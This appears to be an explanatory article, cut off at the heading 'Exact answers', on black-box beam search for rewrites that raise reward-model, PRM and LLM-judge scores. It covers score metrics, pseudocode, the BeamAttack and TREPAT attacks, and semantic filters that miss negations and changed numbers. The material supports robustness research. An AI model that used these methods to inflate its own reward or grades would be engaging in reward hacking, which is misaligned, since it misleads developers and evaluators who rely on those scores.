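# Black-box search for meaning-preserving rewrites that raise reward model scores

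## What does it mean to raise a reward model's score by rewriting a text?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human opinion because they can't pay people to read every answer a model produces in training. But two wordings of the same answer can get quite different scores. Anyone who can submit texts and read the scores can try one rewording after another and keep whichever scores highest. Search procedures automate this. Beam search, for example, carries several promising rewordings from one round to the next.

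Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, then train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has marked the better response of each pair. The usual recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, borrows a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

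$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training doesn't give an individual score, such as 3, a fixed meaning.

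The simplest use of the scores is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on average. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) defines the objective as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers also use scores to filter training data, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. If a wording happens to score well, these systems may return it, keep it in the training data, or train the model to write more like it. Pushing the score far enough can make the answers worse, which is called overoptimization.

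### Process reward models and LLM judges

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning, typically by estimating how likely the step is to be correct. A rule then combines the step scores into one, often by taking their mean or minimum. The rule affects which rewrites can raise the combined score, since appending a high-scoring step can raise the mean but never the minimum.

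An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes pointwise scoring, where the judge grades one answer, from pairwise ranking, where it picks between two. Judges produce the rankings on automatic chatbot leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which gives chatbot makers a motive to find wordings that judges favour. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes this threat and extends it to conferences that might use AI reviewers.

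Much of the older work on searching for rewrites is about text classifiers, which assign a text a label such as "positive" or "toxic" and a probability for each possible label.

Below, "learned scorer" refers to all of these. They work differently, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. A preference reward model has a numerical output layer fitted to human choices, while an LLM judge follows instructions and writes its grade as text. A PRM may never have been trained on chatty answers.

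### The search problem

Let $S$ be any learned scorer, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the original text. The searcher wants

$$\max_{y'} \; S(x, y') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(y, y') \ge \tau \quad \text{and at most } Q \text{ calls to } S.$$

The prompt stays fixed and only the response changes. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, and $\tau$ is the minimum similarity the searcher accepts. This kind of test is called a semantic filter. $Q$ is the query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formulates the problem for classifiers in the same way, with a query budget and a "perturbation budget" that limits the size of the change.

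Without the similarity constraint, the problem is different and often easy. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports an attack that produced nonsense text with a mean score of +16.86 from a Skywork preference reward model, while GPT-5's reference answers to the same prompts averaged +8.12. A high score for gibberish proves that the reward model has a flaw, but it is little evidence of whether the model gives similar scores to two sensible phrasings of the same answer.

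No search can try every paraphrase, so the result is the best rewrite that one procedure found within its budget. That rewrite's score is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a search that finds no higher-scoring rewrite does not show that the reward model is robust.

Black-box access means that the searcher can submit texts and see the results, but not the model's weights or gradients. A company that offers a scorer over the internet usually gives its customers only this kind of access. The result may be a numerical score or only a verdict. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls these settings score-based and decision-based, and considers score-based attacks generally stronger. For example, *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes how TextFooler uses a text classifier's output scores to work out how much each word contributes, and then replaces words greedily.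 A label alone would be little help there, because most one-word changes don't alter it. Decision-based attacks on classifiers have to search along the boundary where the label changes, which *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says can take up to tens of thousands of queries.

A searcher can often turn a pairwise LLM judge's verdicts into a usable number. Yang and colleagues coded win and lose as +1 and −1, and Arena-Hard's five possible verdicts from +2 to −2. They ran every comparison twice, with the answers in swapped positions, and averaged the results, which also produces in-between values. Their method raised scores even with a budget of 25 interactions. The gap between that figure and the tens of thousands for classifiers does not measure the value of a numeric score, because Yang and colleagues targeted LLM judges with a quite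 different attack. Some judge-like reward models also expose the probability of the word that names the winner, which a search can use as well as a score.

### What a higher score can mean

Suppose someone asks when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, and the original answer is "It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970." Imagine three rewrites, each of which scores higher than the original:

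- "The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, clearly entered into force in 1970." The reader learns nothing new and the answer is no easier to use. The score has gone up while quality has not, which is inflation.
- "1970. The treaty had opened for signature two years earlier." The facts are the same, but the answer now comes first. This is a real improvement, and a good scorer ought to reward it.
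- "The treaty clearly entered into force in 1968." It looks much like the original and is wrong. This is a correctness flip.

A rewrite can preserve a text's meaning and still change its quality, because clarity and order are part of quality. A score gain on a faithful rewrite therefore doesn't prove that the scorer is faulty. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) encounter the same problem with lower scores in *reWordBench*, a benchmark of reworded inputs for preference reward models. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning, but a lower score for worse style would be fair.

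Telling the three apart requires a measurement from outside the scorer. This can be easy for mathematical reasoning. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), a stress test for PRMs, checks the final answer of each chain against the known solution. Open-ended questions may have no such check, so researchers fall back on human readers or a second, stronger model.

### Measures of gain

The score gain of a rewrite is $\Delta = S(x,y') - S(x,y)$, and the mean score gain is its average over a set of texts. When Shihab and colleagues inserted redundant restatements into reasoning chains and scored them with the PRM Math-Shepherd, the mean score fell by 0.027, but 22.4% of the chains gained more than a tenth of their original score. Those gains matter far more than the mean to someone who can choose which chains to alter, or who searches and keeps only the rewrites that raise the score.

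The second number is the inflation rate, the share of texts whose score rises by more than some threshold. Shihab and colleagues count a chain as inflated when $S(x,y') > (1+\tau)\,S(x,y)$, with $\tau = 0.1$. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the similarity threshold above.

"Attack success rate" is the most quoted measure and the least uniform. At least three definitions are in use:

| Work | Scorer | A success is |
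|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLM judges | a rewrite that scores strictly higher than the original |
| *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* | preference reward model | an output that scores higher than a reference answer to the same prompt |
| Bukharin and colleagues | preference reward models | a pair that the target model ranks one way and a "gold" measure of quality ranks the other way |

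The first definition is lenient because a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues report success rates above 65% by this measure. Search makes it more lenient, because the searcher reports the best score from many tries. If a judge's grades vary at random from one run to the next, 25 gradings of the *same* text will usually include one above the first. A fair test therefore needs a baseline with the same number of calls, and Yang and colleagues ran one that picked its edits at random.

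The third definition comes from Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They found that two very similar responses can meet it by luck, so they added a strict version, which requires the target score to be above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt and the gold score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. Against a small preference reward model, with a larger one supplying the gold score, TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the ordinary definition and on none by the strict one. A synonym swap that really kept the meaning would leave quality about the same, so it could almost never meet the strict definition, even if it raised the target score. The strict definition is built to catch bad answers with high scores, and it misses inflated scores for answers whose quality hasn't changed.

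Counting flipped rankings is the measure closest to how people use reward models. A ranking flips when the model scores a better response $y_w$ above a worse one $y_l$ before the rewording but not after it. Wu and colleagues reword both responses in the same way, so that any change of style affects both, and report the fall in ranking accuracy. In the mathematics part of their benchmark, the correct solutions always gave the final answer in a box and the wrong ones always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a preference reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Flipping a ranking is easier for a search that can rewrite the worse response alone, because it only has to raise that response's score by more than the gap between the two. A gain of half a point therefore flips only the pairs whose scores are less than half a point apart. Wu and colleagues also found rewordings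 that barely changed the rankings but changed the raw scores drastically.

### Why raw gains do not compare

A gain of 1.5 is not the same size everywhere, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows part of the reason. Suppose we add a constant $C(x)$ to all of a trained reward model's scores for prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt. Every difference within a prompt stays the same, so the predicted preferences don't change, and the new model fits the training data exactly as well as the old one. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about the training objective, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves it for rankings of any length. The typical score may therefore be +10 on one prompt and −10 on another for no reason.

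Such a shift is harmless for many purposes. *Poolwise* (2026) lists the operations it doesn't affect, including pairwise comparison and best-of-$n$ within one prompt. But when developers filter data by keeping the top-scoring fraction of a pool that mixes prompts, the shift changes which responses survive. Reward models that learn from absolute grades have no free constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows training on comparisons across prompts, which would fix the score levels of different prompts relative to one another.

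The constant also cancels out of the score gain, since it appears in both terms, but it does affect the percentage gain. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is 20%, but if 10 is added to both scores, the same rise is about 1%. With negative scores, the 10% rule can even count a drop as inflation. A score that fell from −2.0 to −2.1 would qualify, because −2.1 is greater than −2.2, which is 1.1 times the original score. The rule suits PRMs whose scores behave like probabilities, but it makes no sense for a typical preference reward model.

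In theory, the formula fixes the scale of the scores, since a one-point difference always means the same odds, but actual reward models are trained with different losses and data, and their outputs spread over different ranges. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats raw rewards from different reward systems as not directly comparable, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model by its lowest and highest score over the whole dataset. This rescaling adjusts for differences between models but not between prompts, and one extreme response can stretch the whole scale.

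A better unit is the spread of scores for the prompt at hand. Score a batch of ordinary responses to $x$, take their standard deviation $s(x)$, and report

$$\frac{S(x,y') - S(x,y)}{s(x)}.$$

The gain measured in standard deviations doesn't change if someone multiplies all the scores by a positive number or adds a constant for each prompt. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, a gain of one point is 2.5 standard deviations and would move a middling answer above nearly all the others in best-of-$n$ selection. If the standard deviation is 4, the same gain hardly matters. *DARC* (2026) standardises scores per prompt in this way before combining several scorers, and the strict test of Bukharin and colleagues uses the same idea.

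Measuring gains in standard deviations instead of raw points can reverse a comparison between scorers. In a trial on AI-reviewed research papers, Yang and colleagues raised the mean score from 5.67 to 7.63 with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, but only from 7.90 to 8.38 with Llama 3.3 70B. The starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.97 under DeepSeek-R1 and 0.07 under Llama, so the gains were about 2 and about 7 standard deviations, respectively. This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the spread of starting scores rather than the spread of scores for rival answers to one prompt, but it is a reason to be wary of ranking scorers by raw points.

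Dividing a gain by the spread of scores makes the result depend on which responses are in the batch. If the answers are nearly identical, the spread is tiny and even a small gain looks large. If a judge gives every answer an 8, the spread is zero and the division is impossible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the scores need not follow a bell curve, so "two standard deviations" doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. When enough scored responses are available, it is safer to also report the share of them that the rewrite overtakes.

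## How does a beam search over rewrites work?

Beam search builds a rewrite out of small edits, one per round. At the end of each round it keeps the $w$ highest-scoring texts, and the next round edits only those. The beam width is $w$, and the number of rounds is the search depth, $d$. With $w = 1$ this is greedy search, which always continues from the best text. The usual reference for beam search is Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis on speech recognition.

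If a response has 20 places where a synonym would fit, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of swaps, far more than any realistic query budget allows. A beam search with width 5 and depth 5 needs at most 421 queries for the same 20 swaps, though it never tries more than five of them together.

### The steps of a round

The search starts from the original response $y$, which the searcher scores once as a baseline. Rewrite operators then turn it into new candidates. An operator can be as small as a synonym swap or as large as prompting a language model to write a more formal version. The branching factor $b$ is the number of candidates generated from each kept text.

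Different sequences of edits often produce the same text. Replacing the second word and then the ninth gives the same result as replacing them in the opposite order, so the search removes duplicates to avoid scoring the same text twice. The semantic filter then discards candidates whose meaning has changed too much. It should compare each candidate with the original response, not its immediate parent, because small changes in meaning can add up to a large one.

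Only the surviving candidates go to the scorer. The search keeps the best $w$ of them and starts the next round:

```
scores = {y: S(x, y)}                      # one query
beam = [y]
repeat d times:
    children = b rewrites of each text in beam
    remove duplicates and texts already in scores
    remove every child with sim(y, child) < tau
    if no children remain, or the stopping rule applies: stop
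    for each child: scores[child] = S(x, child)    # one query each
    beam = the w highest-scoring children
return the highest-scoring text in scores
```

The filter comes before the scorer because queries are scarce and the filter doesn't use any. A searcher can run a sentence-similarity model on their own computer as often as they like. If 40% of the candidates fail, filtering first avoids 40% of the queries on rewrites. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) uses this order in a beam search for rewordings that make AI reasoning systems fail. It tests only the candidates that pass its meaning check, and each of those counts towards the budget.

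The alternative is to filter at the end, as *TASA* (2022) does in an attack on question-answering models. Invalid texts may then take up places in the beam, and rewrites of them will usually be invalid too. But *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) criticises beam search attacks with fixed filters for discarding candidates too soon, when a later stage might have needed them. A text that fails the filter might pass after one more edit restores what was lost. However, the searcher would have to use queries on invalid texts in the hope of repairing them, which is hard to justify when queries are limited.

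### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible edits, A, B and C, and the depth is 2. The scores are:

| Text | Score | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| original | 1.0 | |
| A | 1.4 | yes |
| B | 1.2 | yes |
| C | 0.9 | yes |
| A+B | 1.5 | yes |
| B+C | 1.9 | yes |
| A+C | 2.2 | no |

Two edits can each pass the filter alone but fail when combined. If a sentence contains two hedges, edit A might remove one and edit C the other, and the filter might pass the sentence with either hedge missing but reject it with both missing.

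With a width of 1, the search scores all three edits in the first round and keeps A. The second round produces A+B and A+C. The filter rejects A+C, so the search ends with A+B at 1.5. This takes five queries, one each for the original, the three single edits and A+B.

With a width of 2, the search keeps both A and B. The second round produces four candidates, but two of them are the same text, A+B, and A+C fails the filter again. The search scores A+B and B+C and returns B+C, which scores 1.9. It uses six queries in total, so one extra query raises the final score by 0.4.

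Greedy search misses B+C because the edits interact. C lowers the score when applied alone, but adds 0.7 to a text that already contains B. A beam width of 2 is enough here because there are only three edits, so the two the search keeps must include at least one edit from every pair. With a fourth edit, the best pair could consist of the two edits that scored lowest alone, and a width of 2 would miss it.

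In principle, this problem can be severe. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies beam search in a different setting, where a scorer guides the search as it writes a text token by token. It constructs a case with texts of $H$ tokens where any width up to $2^{H/2-1}$ leads to a poor result, because by the halfway point the search has dropped every text with a certain first token. For a text of 40 tokens, that means widths up to about 524,000. The case is contrived and doesn't show how often real rewrites behave like this, but it rules out any general guarantee that a moderately wide beam will find the best text.

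### Counting the queries

The maximum number of queries follows from the steps. The original costs one. The first round has only one text to edit, so it costs at most $b$. Each of the remaining $d-1$ rounds edits up to $w$ texts and makes $b$ candidates from each. The total is at most

$$1 + b + (d-1)\,w\,b.$$

With $b = 10$, $w = 5$ and $d = 4$, the bound is $1 + 10 + 150 = 161$. In the worked example, with $b = 3$, the bound is 7 for $w = 1$ and 10 for $w = 2$. The actual counts of 5 and 6 are lower because each kept text had only two edits left to try, and duplicates and filtered texts are not counted.

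The bound excludes queries made outside the loop. Many systems first test every word to find the ones that matter most, which adds roughly one query per word. Scoring each pair in both orders with an LLM judge, as Yang and colleagues did, doubles the count.

### BeamAttack

The two best documented systems that run a beam search over meaning-preserving rewrites, BeamAttack and TREPAT, attack text classifiers. Both search for rewrites that lower the probability of the original label, and they succeed when the predicted label changes. No published study appears to have run this kind of search directly on a preference reward model.

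*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) builds rewrites from single-word substitutions. It first ranks the words by how far the probability of the correct label falls when each one is replaced with a meaningless placeholder. It then collects possible substitutes for each word from a store of synonyms and from the language model BERT, which predicts words that fit the gap. It discards substitutes that are a different part of speech from the original word, and any that lower the text's similarity to the original to 0.5 or less, as measured by a sentence encoder.

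The beam search goes through the words from most to least important and keeps the 10 best texts at each step. It ranks texts from the previous step together with the new ones, so a bad substitution can't displace a better text. In one film review, replacing only "empathy" with "pity" changed BERT's classification from positive to negative. TextFooler, the greedy method, needed three substitutions for the same sentence, including "specs" for "characters".

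The filter in the published pseudocode has a gap because it tests each substitution in an otherwise unchanged text, and no other step tests combinations. In the worked example, it would pass A and C separately without testing A+C, so the search would return A+C with its score of 2.2.

Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, BeamAttack succeeded on 97.9% of texts and changed 9.7% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 90.5% and changed 20.9%. The two systems also get their substitute words from different sources, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using beam search instead of greedy search. BeamAttack also used about 650 queries per review, compared with 114 for TextFooler. But on two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, BeamAttack changed about twice as many words as the rival that changed the fewest.

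A team at the University of Zurich used the same name for a system that came second in a 2024 competition to fool misinformation classifiers. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) describes the competition entry, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it in more detail. In this version, the language model RoBERTa suggests substitutes for words, and the search can also skip a word to avoid an unnecessary change or delete it. Deletion helps fool classifiers that are hard to fool otherwise, but it can break the grammar.

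The Zurich system keeps searching until it has several rewrites that change the label, usually 10, then returns the one that the similarity model BLEURT rates closest to the original. The search doesn't check meaning before that point, so it scores even absurd candidates, and BLEURT can choose only among the rewrites that changed the label.

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a success rate of over 99%, although the paper's own tally is 97.16%, from 6,503 successful rewrites. In the competition's human evaluation, readers judged that 7% of a sample of the system's rewrites preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted the classifier that developers had specially trained to resist attacks, so 7% may be too pessimistic for the system as a whole. But the system can change the meaning on any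 task, because RoBERTa suggests words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The search then picks whichever word moves the classifier most, which can produce nonsense such as a rewrite in which the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants".

### TREPAT

Language models can paraphrase whole sentences, but their paraphrases tend to change many things at once when a single change would often have been enough. TREPAT, the system introduced in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), therefore splits paraphrases into separate changes. It cuts a text into sentences or phrases and asks a language model for five rephrasings of each. It then aligns each rephrasing with the original, using a standard edit-distance algorithm, and extracts the individual changes.

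For example, one model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT extracts three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". The beam search can then try these changes alone or together.

TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words. These often come from a rephrasing that moved a phrase, and applying half of a move loses or repeats the phrase. It also discards changes that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the text. These rules don't test whether a change preserves meaning, so TREPAT relies on the language model having followed its instructions to preserve it.

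The beam width is 5, which is about the number of changes in a typical rephrasing. Each part of the text can change only once. If the search runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best text so far and the search starts again. Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. But the attack uses the classifier's probability, whereas a real user would learn only whether a post was blocked.

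| System | Classifiers | Texts | Beam width | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CNN, LSTM, BERT | film reviews, sentence pairs | 10 | 92–100% | 126–2,136 on average |
| Fazla and colleagues | BiLSTM, BERT, hardened RoBERTa | news, propaganda, claims, rumours, COVID-19 posts | 10–60 | 80–100% | 499–15,458 on average |
| Przybyła and colleagues | BiLSTM, BERT, Gemma 2B and 7B | news, propaganda, claims, rumours | 5 | 13–58% | at most 50 |

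The ranges cover different combinations of dataset and classifier. TREPAT's lower success rates mostly reflect the limit of 50 queries. Przybyła and colleagues ran the Zurich version of BeamAttack under the same limit, with its smallest settings, and it failed on every news article. With unlimited queries, it had succeeded on all of them against a BERT classifier, using about 4,300 queries each. The articles average about 709 words, so a method that tests every word first would use all 50 queries before making an edit. With 250 queries per text, the methods designed for unlimited queries began to have an advantage.

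A simpler version of TREPAT submits the language model's rephrasings whole, without a beam search over small changes. Within 50 queries, it changed the classifier's answer more often than the full system in all 16 combinations of task and classifier. Against BERT on the fact-checking task, for instance, it succeeded on 64% of texts and the full system on 44%. But the full system's successful rewrites were closer to the originals in all 16 combinations, as measured by BLEURT.

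Human readers gave some support to that. Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the best rival method for each task and classifier, usually a version of the greedy word-replacement attack BERT-ATTACK. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. These figures can't be compared with the 7% for BeamAttack, because a rewrite can preserve meaning better than its rival and still change it. TREPAT's mistakes were often odd phrasings, such as "american 1986 american movie", while BERT-ATTACK changed the film's date to 1987.

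### What changes with a reward model

Several experiments on reward models and LLM judges come close to this procedure, but each lacks part of it. Bukharin and colleagues ran TextFooler against preference reward models, which is in effect a word-substitution search with a beam width of 1. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) repeatedly paraphrases both the better and the worse response until the reward model reverses its preference. GPT-4o does the rewriting, but the method uses the reward model's gradients to choose which words to change, so it needs access to the weights. It also follows a single path.

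*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) needs only black-box access and improves its candidates over several rounds, but those candidates are descriptions of possible biases rather than edits to one text. It found, for example, that a leading Skywork reward model often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between words. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* trains a language model on the reward model's scores and doesn't require the output to preserve any meaning.

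*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searches for paraphrases of a paper's abstract that raise an LLM reviewer's score. The method filters the paraphrases for similarity and fluency, then shows those that pass, with their scores, to a language model and asks for a better one. This is close to beam search, but the model draws on the whole list for each new paraphrase instead of editing one kept text. Yang and colleagues used a bandit algorithm, which learns from the scores which kinds of edit to try next.

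Predictions of how beam search would behave on a preference reward model therefore still rest on results from other settings. The loop would carry over unchanged, but some of the steps around it wouldn't. BeamAttack is designed to lower the probability of the current label, so it starts with the words that most support that label. A search for higher reward scores should start with the words whose removal raises the score most.

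The larger difference is that a search against a classifier can stop once the label changes, because the attack has worked. A preference reward model has no such boundary, and a rewrite that has gained one point might gain another in the next round. The searcher has to choose a stopping rule, and that choice affects how the result should be interpreted.

The simplest stopping rule is to use the whole query budget. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* does this with reasoning systems, continuing to search after it finds a failure. Using the whole budget also makes comparisons fair. The paper compares searches that keep the highest-scoring candidates with one that keeps candidates at random. Both get the same starting texts, edits, width and query cap, so any difference in results comes from how they choose which texts to keep.

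The search can also stop at a target gain, such as two standard deviations of the scores for ordinary responses to the prompt. *TASA*, for example, can stop once every score in the beam is above a threshold. Another option is to stop after several rounds without improvement, which saves queries but may end the search just before it finds two edits that raise the score only when combined.

If the search is rewriting the worse of two responses, the better one's score can serve as the boundary, and the search can stop when a rewrite scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* similarly stops when the preference reverses. A narrow win may not mean much, so it makes sense to require a margin. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI decision models that includes a beam search, continues until the answer is on the wrong side of the boundary by 0.1.

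A search that stops as soon as the classifier's label flips shows whether a flip is possible and how few edits it takes, but not how far the score can rise. Most of Fazla and colleagues' successful rewrites changed only one word, so their searches usually ended long before the classifier's score had moved as far as it could. Their success rate is therefore poor evidence of how much a search could raise a reward model's score.

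Code written for classifiers can also lose the best result. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes a beam search with a default width of 8. After each round, it replaces its stored best result with the best text of that round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. This does no harm when the search ends at the first success. But if the worked example had a fourth edit and the best text in a third round scored 1.7, a search that ran this loop to a fixed depth would return that text, although it had already found one that scored 1.9.

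## How does the search check that the meaning has not changed?

A search can produce hundreds of rewrites of one text, too many for a person to compare with the original, so the semantic filter has to be a program. Programs measure meaning only indirectly, by checking things that usually go along with it, such as whether two texts are about the same subject or whether each implies the other. If the filter rejects a faithful rewrite, the search only loses a candidate. Accepting an unfaithful one does more damage, because its higher score may be justified by a change in what the text claims.

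### Similarity scores

Many filters use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, so the filter takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(y,y') = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of $y$ and $y'$. A value of 1 means that they point the same way. The calculation is fast, but it can miss the word "not". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a long sentence about a US grant programme, in which additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Any threshold that accepts the harmless edit also accepts the one that reverses the meaning.

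Several embedding models share this problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The models did better across a whole benchmark of sentence pairs, but when human annotators had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the negation still scored at least as high in about 23% of cases. Every negation had a similarity of at least 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5, which BeamAttack uses with a different encoder, would have let them all through. Some of the models also gave unrelated sentences similarities above 0.6, so a threshold chosen for one model can be useless for another.

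Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is indirect evidence, because matching answers to questions isn't the same as checking a paraphrase, but it suggests that a filter using these models might not reliably detect a changed number.

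BERTScore compares texts word by word instead of reducing each to one vector. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a vector that depends on its context. Each token in one text is then matched with the most similar token in the other, and the similarities are averaged:

$$\mathrm{BERTScore}(y,y') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(h_i, h'_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of the $i$th of the $m$ tokens in $y$, and $h'_j$ that of the $j$th token in $y'$. The usual version also does the matching in the other direction and combines the two results.

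Nearly every token in a lightly edited sentence has a perfect match in the original, so one wrong number barely lowers the average similarity that BERTScore reports. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares "Revenue increased by 4%" with two variants. Changing 4% to 40% gave a score of 0.976, while the smaller change to 3.56% gave 0.964. The model splits "3.56" into three tokens that have no good match in the original sentence, while "40" matches "4" quite well.

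Huang and colleagues also tested whether BERTScore can at least rank changes by size. Within one sentence, it scored the smallest numerical change higher than the largest in 83% to 92% of cases. Across different sentences, its accuracy was 67% for random changes and 48% for changes made by rule, such as shifting a date. A filter depends on comparisons across sentences because it applies one threshold to every text. But the test may make BERTScore look somewhat worse than it is because it measured changes in absolute terms, so a shift from 1,000 to 1,010 counted as larger than a shift from 2 to 9.

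The Zurich version of BeamAttack uses BLEURT to pick its final rewrite, but BLEURT has the same problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which BERTScore and BLEURT scores both stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

### Entailment, language models and fluency

A stricter filter tests what follows from what. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate the probability of this for a pair of texts. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, ran the test in both directions on rewrites meant to fool text classifiers, and kept the lower probability:

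$$M(y,y') = \min\big(P(y \text{ entails } y'),\; P(y' \text{ entails } y)\big).$$

Entailment has to be tested in both directions to catch both lost and added claims. Suppose a rewrite of the treaty answer says only that the treaty entered into force in 1970 and omits that it opened for signature in 1968. The original entails the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't entail the original, so the reverse test catches the omission. If a rewrite adds a claim that the original doesn't entail, the forward test catches it. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-way test to rewrites that shift an LLM judge's harmfulness score.

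Chen and Besenk had people check the filter's decisions. Of the rewrites it accepted, 94.7% kept the original label, such as "positive review", but annotators thought that 66 of the 108 it rejected had kept the label too. The high precision is striking because the threshold was only 0.08. Chen and Besenk chose that value because a stricter test would have sharply reduced the number of surviving failures, and did not base it on human judgements of meaning.

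Keeping the label is also easier than keeping the meaning. One sample rewrite changes "superb" acting to "good" acting and has an entailment score of 0.74. Another changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scores 0.65, far above the threshold. Changing "superb" to "good" may not matter when classifying a review as positive or negative, but in a response that a reward model is scoring, it changes what the response claims.

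The searcher can instead ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* prompts a model to accept a rewrite only if it preserves the meaning, changes the wording slightly and isn't a copy, and people check some of the results. A language model can, in principle, detect a "not" or a changed figure that cosine similarity misses, but it is at least ten times slower than an embedding. Chen and Besenk also warn of correlated biases when language models both write and verify the rewrites. The risk is greater if the scorer is an LLM judge as well. If all three models treat "studies suggest" and "studies show" as equivalent, the search won't detect the change in meaning.

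None of these tests ensures that the rewrite is good English, and NLI models in particular tolerate broken grammar. Some searches therefore add a limit on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Chen and Besenk use the change in its logarithm,

$$\log \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y')}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},$$

and reject anything above 0.3, so perplexity may rise by about 35%. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* similarly combines a BERTScore threshold with a perplexity limit relative to the original. Measuring the change avoids penalising an original that was already hard to predict. Annotators judged 76% of the rewrites within Chen and Besenk's limit to be fluent. The limit does nothing to protect meaning, since "funding may not be available" is perfectly ordinary English.

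### Exact answers

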